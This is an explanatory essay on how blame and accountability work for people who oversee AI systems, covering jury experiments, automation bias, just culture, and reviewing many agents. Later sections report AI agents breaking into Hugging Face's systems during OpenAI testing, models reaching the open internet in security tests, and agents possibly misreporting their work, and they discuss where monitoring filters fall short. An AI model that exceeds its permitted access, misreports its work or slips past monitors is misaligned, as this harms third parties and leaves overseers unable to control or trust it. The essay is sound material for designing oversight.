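Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, but still gave the user about 50 points of blame. The rating didn't fall any further when the AI also chose the goal. People seem to think that a person who sets such a system to work is partly to blame for what it does, even if they asked for nothing harmful.

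People blamed the AI in the two lower rows more than the person it worked for. They also blamed Jim's security guard, but not his robot, more than Jim. The results for the AI and the robot may differ because people attribute different amounts of freedom to them. But the bank-account user did not clearly own the AI and had no stated duty to watch it, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of oversight.

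However, when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. In another experiment, the researchers added the system's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but their rating of the AI did not fall.

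*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of algorithmic decisions, with 1,153 participants. Participants blamed users and developers heavily. Simple explanations of the AI's decisions did not change this blame, although they might be expected to leave users with less excuse for missing a mistake. Participants blamed users and developers more, but not the AI, if the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited a person's race or gender. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

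### When nobody can sue the machine

American courts can't make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who blame the system have to give its share to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested who receives that share in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They asked 199 people to act as jurors. Each person judged two of four invented cases, including one about a leaked manuscript and one about an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

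About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way at first, so their cases are a useful illustration:

| Allocation | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
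| One scaled up everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | None |
| One moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | None |

If a company had to answer for its software as it does for its employees, it would take the AI's whole share of the fault, as in the second row. By that standard, some of the AI's fault "leaked" to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). But this measure also counts cases where everyone's share rises in proportion, which leaves their fault relative to each other unchanged. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, leakage remained in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). These favoured the deployer at the user's expense in 13 cases, at the victim's expense in 10 and at the expense of both in 3.

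All participants learned that the AI couldn't be at fault, so the study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning this. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, so the 27% may overstate the shift of blame from the AI to the user. The figure is still enough to worry a user whose company deployed the software, because people may blame the user for some of the AI's part once they can't blame the AI.

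The experiment also tested the path model. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, was obliged to prevent it and was able to prevent it. After the AI was removed, they gave at least as much fault to the party with more of these features in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Duty and ability therefore predict who gets more of the fault. But two parties with the same features received similar shares only 37% of the time, so something else also affects how much fault each party gets.

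Real juries make similar divisions. In 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. But the software could not be a defendant, so the division alone doesn't show how much of the driver's share was for the driver's own conduct and how much was for what the software did.

How much each party pays depends on the liability rule as well as its share of fault. Suppose a jury finds a driver 60% at fault and a manufacturer 40% at fault for an injury with $100,000 in damages. Under proportionate liability, the manufacturer owes $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the manufacturer, even though the driver was more at fault. This helps the victim if the driver has no money.

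### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

The studies conflict most clearly over whether blaming one party reduces the blame for another. It did in Meier and colleagues' third study, whether the parties were human or machine. Adding a developer to the bank-account story also made the user seem less of a cause. But in the triage experiment, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when there was a design failure, without holding the nurse less responsible.

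Some of the conflict comes from how researchers ask the question. Jurors who divide 100% have to take fault from one party to give it to another, while people who rate each party separately can blame everyone. This doesn't explain the bank-account result, since participants there used a separate scale for each party. The content of the stories may matter more. If a story mentions a developer, people have another explanation for what happened, which can make the user's part seem smaller. A flaw in the triage system gives people a reason to blame the hospital, but the nurse still missed the same patient.

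If that is right, the nurse's rating should depend on how hard the mistake was to notice, and a single triage story can't test this. Any nurse in this story could also look responsible, because nurses work directly with patients and are expected to care for them, and because somebody died. An overseer who approves loan applications, or who watches delivery drones from another city, may get more sympathy. The abstract mentions further scenarios and control arrangements, with 3,700 participants in all. Those results could show whether being in or on the loop makes so little difference elsewhere.

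Besides using more stories, researchers need to vary how fair a chance the overseer has to intervene. For example, one nurse on the loop could have five minutes with each patient and a warning about the system's weak points, while another could have ten seconds and no warning. If people held both nurses equally responsible, a hospital could give its nurses less time with each patient without reducing the blame they would face for the system's mistakes.

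## Does the prospect of blame make people better overseers?

The prospect of blame can make people check more carefully, but only under conditions that many workplaces don't meet. People tend to think harder when they know in advance that someone will ask how they reached a decision. If they expect punishment for any bad result, they also have reasons to avoid difficult work and hide mistakes.

### The case for blame as an incentive

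Checking a shelf is dull, and on most nights the warehouse supervisor finds nothing wrong. If she expects to answer for a fire, she has a reason to look anyway. Checking is worth it to her if

effort of checking < (chance of blame if she skips it − chance of blame if she checks) × cost of the blame to her

The threat works only if the difference in brackets is large enough. If she has no key to the chemical store, people will blame her for a fire whatever she does, so the threat adds to her worries without making the driver safer. She also needs to know what people will judge her on. If nobody has told her that her round includes the store, she may spend the hour elsewhere. And if the company blames her even for a fire caused by a mislabelled drum, part of the threat is a penalty for bad luck that she can't avoid by being careful. The difference could even be negative, as it might be for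 the auditors whom evaluators judged more harshly because they had looked for a fraud.

Judging a building's fire safety supervisor by results still has some advantages. She may know the building better than whoever writes her safety checklist, and if she is held responsible for fires, she is free to find the best way to prevent them. She also can't satisfy anyone just by completing the checklist.

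National statistics are a poor test of this argument, as South Korea's ambiguous record on workplace deaths shows. Experiments can better isolate the effect of accountability, though most concern ordinary judgments rather than oversight.

### When having to explain oneself helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Accountability weakened some biases, strengthened others and sometimes made no difference. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking if people learned about it before they formed an opinion. It also helped if people didn't know what the audience already thought, and if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about both accuracy and how people reached their conclusions.

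The timing of accountability matters because people who have already made up their minds tend to defend themselves. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, participants read evidence about a criminal case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but those told only after reading the evidence did not.

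*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes three ways in which people respond to an audience. If they know its views and have no earlier position to defend, they tend to adopt those views, which takes little effort. If they don't know its views, they anticipate objections and think more flexibly. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to justify what they did. A supervisor who knows her manager wants the morning deliveries to leave on time is in the first situation, so having to report to him may make her more willing to approve a shelf she has doubts about. Once she has approved it, she is likely to look mostly for ways to justify that decision.

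Working professionals can respond in the same way. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff assessed an advertisement in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. It also made them more confident, whether or not they were right.

Sometimes accountability has little effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. This changed neither their accuracy nor how they made the judgments, though they felt less confident. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgment.

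### Answering for the result or for the method

People can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they did the task (process accountability). Many researchers have preferred process accountability because they worry that pressure for results makes people anxious and reluctant to abandon a failing plan. But most of the experiments behind this view lasted a single session and used tasks in which good methods reliably lead to good results.

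*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, in which 1,850 volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for process, outcome or an equal mixture of the two.

Forecasters in the outcome group received accuracy scores whenever a question was settled. Those in the process group received monthly scores out of 100. Half the score was based on activities that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and following links to news stories. The other half was based on ratings of the group members' written reasoning by trained forecasters, who did not see the forecasts. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation.

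Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Someone who always gives a yes-or-no event a 50% chance scores 0.5. These are the scores for each group's averaged forecasts:

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Mixture | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The outcome group's advantage over the process group was fairly small (d = 0.23) but grew over time. The group held to a mixture of both kinds of accountability also did better than the process group (d = 0.15). However, the process group was better at sharing what it knew, and its explanations helped other forecasters become more accurate.

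A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the corresponding outcome-accountability group (d = 0.49). This is weaker evidence that accountability helps, because the groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters received neither training nor feedback. Training seemed to make little difference in another comparison, but the lack of feedback may explain some of the gap.

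Forecasting suits outcome accountability unusually well. Forecasters had up to 137 questions, so luck largely evened out, and they learned within months whether they had been right. A warehouse supervisor, by contrast, may never have a fire, or may have one after years of careful work. The process scores also rewarded activity that was only loosely connected to accuracy, so a better measure of good work might have narrowed the gap between outcome and process accountability.

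### Checking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. It leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

An experiment reported by Skitka, in *Automation*, shows how heavily people can rely on an automated aid. Eighty students watched gauges and a map on simulated flights. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23% of the students followed all six. But the aid was right so often that students who had it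 still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in 2000, again with students on simulated flights. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Answering for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. This supports the condition that overseers must know what they will be judged on, and must be judged on the right thing. A nurse who answers for how quickly she clears a list of patients has little reason to question the triage system.

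Professionals responded less clearly. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect of making them accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and pilots, who also made fewer errors if they felt accountable. But these feelings weren't randomly assigned, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to have them. *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work* (Jønsson and Fasano, 2025) distinguishes the responsibility an organisation assigns from the responsibility a person feels. The pilots' results suggest that an employer can't make people feel responsible just by telling them they are.

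Accountability may help most when an automated aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

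Research on newer AI systems offers mostly indirect evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, task and interface. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe research on modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. Many experiments also change what users see rather than what they are held responsible for. For example, the experiments compared in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) include tests of disclaimers, explanations and highlighted text.

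*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that resembled their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. That may explain the difference, but experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill. To separate the two, researchers could give doctors the same scans and the same AI, and tell only half of them that a colleague would review how they checked its advice.

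### Defensive decisions and empty posts

An overseer who fears blame can protect herself in ways that don't protect anyone else. If the supervisor evacuates the warehouse at every odd smell, nobody can accuse her of ignoring a warning, but she will nearly always interrupt the work for nothing.

The best evidence on defensive decisions comes from medicine. In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Ninety-three percent said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Forty-two percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. Doctors facing high insurance costs had reasons to exaggerate, so the survey is better evidence that defensive medicine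 exists than of how common it is.

Stronger evidence comes from a 2019 study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber of American military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment but other patients could. They estimated that this immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit led to extra treatment that did not improve patients' health.

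Legal pressure can also improve safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five American states that had capped some malpractice damages, and found that preventable harm to hospital patients generally increased afterwards. The two results are hard to reconcile completely, but hospitals may respond to liability by improving their systems, while individual doctors respond by ordering more tests. Neither study looks separately at people who oversee others.

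There is less evidence that blame makes people refuse oversight jobs. The Pennsylvania doctors gave up procedures and patients, not supervisory posts. Hall (2015) reviews studies that link accountability to both job satisfaction and job tension, and a suggestion that too much or too little accountability can be harmful. The most careful candidates may be the first to turn down a job that makes them answerable for every fire at a company but gives them no staff or authority. That is a reasonable prediction, but surveys of doctors don't test it.

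### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Overseers depend on other people's reports. If a worker realises in the morning that he stored two incompatible chemicals together overnight, he can tell his supervisor or quietly move one of them. If he expects to lose his job, he will probably move it, and she won't learn that the labels are confusing. She could hide a missed inspection round for the same reason.

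The "just culture" that Reason recommended would spare workers punishment for honest mistakes. American aviation has had a version of it since 1976. NASA, rather than the regulator, collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, partly because pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

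Denmark is often cited as evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 2001, its parliament gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. The rise is too large and sudden to be chance, but Denmark had also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment may not explain all of it.

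More reports don't necessarily mean more safety, or less. The number of reports is

number of mistakes × share of mistakes that people report

Suppose a warehouse has 100 storage mistakes a year and workers report 10% of them. If the company stops punishing mistakes, persuades workers to report half of them, and uses the reports to reduce mistakes to 80 a year, the number of reports rises from 10 to 40. An executive who judges supervisors by the number of reports would think the warehouse had become four times as dangerous.

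In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better-rated leadership had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight units are too few for firm conclusions, and leaders were not assigned at random. But the study is a good reason not to rank overseers by recorded errors alone.

Adopting a policy may also change little. Marc Edwards studied American hospitals in 2018 and concluded that widespread adoption of just-culture training had not reduced the culture of blame or staff's reluctance to report. There is fairly good field evidence that protecting staff can increase reporting, at least when they believe in the protection, but much weaker evidence that it reduces harm.

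Supervisors can protect people who report mistakes and still correct bad work, for example by correcting a worker who stores chemicals badly without punishing him for admitting it. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Safety-Specific Leader Reward and Punishment Omission to Safety Compliance Behavior*, surveyed 307 workers in dangerous industries in China twice, two weeks apart. Workers whose supervisors let poor safety performance pass were less sure what their safety duties were, and they reported following safety rules less. The survey can't show which caused which.

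### Judging the check instead of the fire

Rare accidents are a poor measure of how careful an overseer is. Suppose a careful supervisor has a 1% chance of a fire each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. Over ten years, a company that dismisses every supervisor who has a fire would dismiss about 10% of the careful ones and only about 18% of the careless ones.

Checks happen every night, so they are much more informative. Suppose careful supervisors complete their round on 95% of nights and careless ones on 50%. An inspector picks ten nights at random and passes anyone who completed at least nine rounds. About 91% of careful supervisors and 1% of careless ones will pass. The company can do this before anybody gets hurt and find out whether the supervisors who fail were lazy or had too many buildings to cover.

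Supervisors may learn to produce evidence of checking without looking at anything. It is easy to sign a roster, or to add the links and comments that raised forecasters' process scores. A better test would include something to find. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The warehouse company could place an empty, wrongly labelled drum on a shelf and see whether the supervisor finds it. Such tests would restore some of the advantages of outcome accountability, because the supervisor would get frequent results that depend mostly on her own work.

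Reviewers assessing someone who oversees an AI system should examine the decisions she accepted as well as those she overruled, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If they examine only those she overruled, she can avoid scrutiny by always agreeing with the system. They should also record how long she had for each decision and what she could see, since a rushed approval may result more from the schedule than from a lack of effort.

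A serious accident should still prompt a review, because it may reveal a danger that the checklist missed. But the reviewer could start by reading records from the night of the fire mixed with records from several quiet nights, without knowing which are which. If the supervisor's round on the night of the fire looks as thorough as a good round on any other night, the company has little reason to punish her and a strong reason to change what the round covers.

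## Can one person be accountable for many AI agents?

One person can be accountable for many AI agents, but only if she learns of their most dangerous actions in time and has the knowledge and power to stop them. Some companies already run far more agents than anyone could watch. Whether an overseer has a fair chance of preventing harm therefore depends mostly on decisions other people made before her shift began.

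An AI agent turns a person's goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools, for example by editing files or placing orders. People can check a chatbot's answer before they use it, but an agent may act before anyone checks.

### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on routine research tasks. They argue that effective oversight requires:

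- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of what it does, including the steps between the goal and the result;
- control over its behaviour, such as which files it may open;
- intervention early enough to prevent serious harm.

On the path model, an overseer's capacity to prevent harm includes knowledge, observation and ways to intervene. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on ways to intervene and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Adding a request for confirmation is easier than giving people a usable account of what an agent has done.

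One of the laboratory's agents had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the result alone. The scientists noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

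Checking the steps can take a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents worked together on a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An overseer with access to this log could in theory find any mistake in it, but she could not do this for dozens of agents at once.

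Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They also want organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt a process. These proposals are sensible, but they come from fieldwork and interviews rather than an experiment comparing overseers with and without these supports.

### Fifty agents and one reviewer

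In an invented example, the warehouse company has fifty agents order stock, assign shelves and book deliveries. Together they take 2,000 consequential actions an hour, such as sending a drum of chemicals to a particular shelf. One employee reviews the actions at a rate of one a minute, so she can check 60 an hour, or 3%. She recognizes 80% of the harmful actions she checks.

share of harmful actions caught = share that reach her × share of those that she spots

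If the company picks actions for her at random, she catches 3% × 80% = 2.4% of the harmful ones. If it then installs a filter that sends her the 60 most suspicious actions each hour, and these include 70% of the harmful ones, she catches 70% × 80% = 56%, although she works no harder or better than before.

If four of the 2,000 actions are harmful, she catches about one every ten hours by reviewing at random and misses about 40. With the filter, she catches slightly more than two an hour and misses slightly fewer than two.

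Her effort makes much less difference under random review. If she caught every harmful action she reviewed, her catch rate would rise only from 2.4% to 3%. If she worked twice as fast but was half as likely to spot each harmful action, it would stay at 2.4%. The company would need 34 reviewers like her to check every action.

Most of the numbers depend on other people's decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it affects |
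|---|---|---|
| How many agents run, and what they may do | The company's managers | The 2,000 actions an hour |
| How many reviewers work each shift, and how fast | The company's managers | The 60 reviews an hour |
| How the filter chooses actions | The software's builder, and whoever adjusts it at the company | The 70% that reach her |
| What she can see about each action | The software's builder | The 80% she spots |
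| How carefully she looks | The reviewer | The 80% she spots |

It is fair to hold the supervisor accountable for a dangerous action that was in her queue and that she approved without reading, because she had the duty and the means to stop it. With the filter in place, 30% of harmful actions never reach her and another 14% reach her but she misses them, so 44% still get through. After an accident, the company should find out whether the action was ever in her queue before it asks why she didn't stop it.

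Spotting a harmful action doesn't always prevent the harm. Her managers decide whether the agents wait for her decision. If the agents wait, she can refuse to allow the action. If they carry on while she reads, half of the harm she spots might already be irreversible, and she would then prevent only 28% of the total harm.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers have studied this question for decades with robots, drones and aircraft. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues developed a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can manage:

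number of machines = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time it then needs from a person) + 1

A person can manage ten robots if each works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. In the warehouse example, each agent takes a consequential action about every 90 seconds, and each review takes 60 seconds. If every action had to wait for approval, the same formula would give 2.5, so one reviewer could keep two agents busy but would fall behind with three. The formula assumes that machines need attention one at a time, but in practice several may need help at once, and the person has to remember what each was doing.

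In an experiment published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. People in charge of 16 performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain also suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the warehouse reviewer, who is busy every minute, has too much to do even with only 60 actions to check.

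These figures don't transfer directly to AI agents, which can do far more things than a missile can and may change their plans halfway through or give a misleading account of what they have done. In *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article by the AI company Anthropic, an engineer called Kai says he usually runs three or four sessions of the company's coding agent in parallel and checks in when he needs to. This is one satisfied customer's account, but his number is much closer to the formula's answer than to fifty.

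Cummings and Guerlain measured performance rather than blame. The experiments on blame for triage systems and automated cars gave each overseer one system to watch, so they don't show whether people would be more lenient towards someone who had fifty. Researchers could describe the same missed action to every participant and vary only whether the overseer was responsible for one agent, five or fifty. If people care about the overseer's real chance of catching it, they should blame her less as the number rises. If formal control matters more, as it seemed to for Robyn in the automated car, the number may make little difference. A larger number could even increase blame, because people may assume that anyone in charge of fifty agents is senior and competent.

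### What people approve

Many agents ask a person for permission before they do something risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

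If 97% of requests are safe, a careful user should approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the subject was how they handled requests. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. (People who click quickly may also get through more requests, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.)

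If the warehouse reviewer spotted 13.6% of the harmful actions in her queue instead of 80%, she would catch only 9.5% of all harmful actions, even with the filter. At 5%, she would catch 3.5%. The 80% figure now looks optimistic, though she should do better than Anthropic's testers, because checking actions is her whole job and she knows the filter has flagged these as suspicious. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it went wrong.

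Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. It published the result while making that check the default for many of its customers, so it had a commercial reason to present human review unfavourably. Still, the figures also show that human review added little to the automated check. People refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. An organisation that adds a human reviewer after an automated filter should therefore test whether the reviewer catches what the filter misses.

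Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users had chosen between the two methods, so differences between users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

With the automated check on, most requests never reach the user. If the check lets a destructive command through, she had no warning to ignore. But she chose to run the agent that way, or at least didn't change the setting, and people may blame her for that, as they blamed passengers in driverless taxis. Anthropic accepts that the check does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

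Other evidence suggests that people are giving up step-by-step approval. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that its coding agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and that experienced users let it act without approval more often. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey by the software vendor JumpCloud. The share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share that let agents take such actions with no human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. These changes are large, though a vendor's survey is a rough guide at best.

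### Losing the ability to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases where practice matters most.

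A reviewer who used to plan the warehouse's storage herself knows which chemicals react with each other. After two years of approving agents' plans, she may have forgotten some of this, and her replacement may never have learned it. Either of them could satisfy a rule that requires a person to approve each action.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate AI systems and train new ones. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce agents whose plans are easy to skim but not necessarily sound. The next reviewer would then find mistakes even harder to notice.

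The loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed less brain connectivity, and research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The first study tested essay writers rather than overseers, and the second doesn't show that the programmers had lost any skill. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes several steps in a row and the user has to keep up.

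Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks. Reviewers could also write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make it harder simply to agree. Nobody should give an approval they benefit from. Employers could track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They also suggest planting known errors, like the mislabelled drum the warehouse company could leave on a shelf.

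All of this takes time away from reviewing. Suppose the warehouse reviewer spends one hour of an eight-hour shift planning storage without AI and takes a ten-minute break in each of the other seven. She then checks 350 actions instead of 480. The company has to hire more people, run fewer agents or accept that she will review even fewer of the agents' actions. If it keeps the same targets and tells her to maintain her skills, it has given her another duty without the means to fulfil it.

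### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic published figures about its own agents in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month.

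If both figures describe the same agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. That is close to the 40 in the warehouse example, though many of the real decisions were probably trivial. If each person checked one decision a minute, checking them all would take more than 22,000 people on duty at all times.

Anthropic instead has software screen every action before it happens. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. Another system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two records in every 1,000, which implies people see about one record in every one or two million.

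Fifty cases a week is few enough for people to investigate each one properly, so Anthropic's software does for them what the filter did for the warehouse reviewer. But the published figures count only what the software stopped or flagged, and a low count could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the software rarely detects it. The figures don't include the equivalent of the 70%, which is the share of harmful actions that the software catches or passes on to a person. Anthropic could estimate that share with planted errors. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents, so they could run this test.

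The people who review those 50 cases can reasonably be held accountable for how they handle them, but not for everything that 30,000 agents do. Whoever sets the software's threshold and whoever approves the number of agents should answer for what never reaches the reviewers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck elsewhere at Anthropic. A manager under pressure to deliver can relieve such a bottleneck by adding reviewers or by asking the existing ones to look less carefully.

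### Who was watching at OpenAI?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the test involved about 1,200 agents and that about 700 joined the attack. One person would need 20 hours to spend a minute checking each of the 1,200. It would therefore be unreasonable to blame whoever was on duty merely for being on duty. It would be more reasonable to blame that person if they had ignored an alert, or to blame anyone who had approved the test knowing that no alert would reach anybody.

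OpenAI answered for the attack as a company. It paused some of its training, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI and METR each published a report on what had happened. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised regular reports, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Public reports and a costly pause are real consequences. To hold individuals accountable as well, the company would have to establish who decided to run so many agents together, who judged that they were safely isolated, and who was responsible for stopping them. The same questions applied to Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

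Anthropic has also learned of problems late. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million records to identify four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. At a minute per record, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, so only software could have done the search. Keeping the records let Anthropic find out what had happened, but too late to prevent any harm. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so Anthropic and the partner might each have a reason to blame the other.

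### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of the conditions for effective oversight into legal duties. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Many agents that write code or order stock would fall outside this category.

Article 14 is about design. The company that builds a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

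- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the builder and the authorities.

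These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Legislators have postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that European safety laws already cover. Until then, an overseer in most of these settings can't rely on the two articles to demand more time or authority.

Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee. The Act sets a minimum number of people in one case. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A single staffing ratio would suit few other uses, because the right number of people depends on how fast a system works and how serious its mistakes are.

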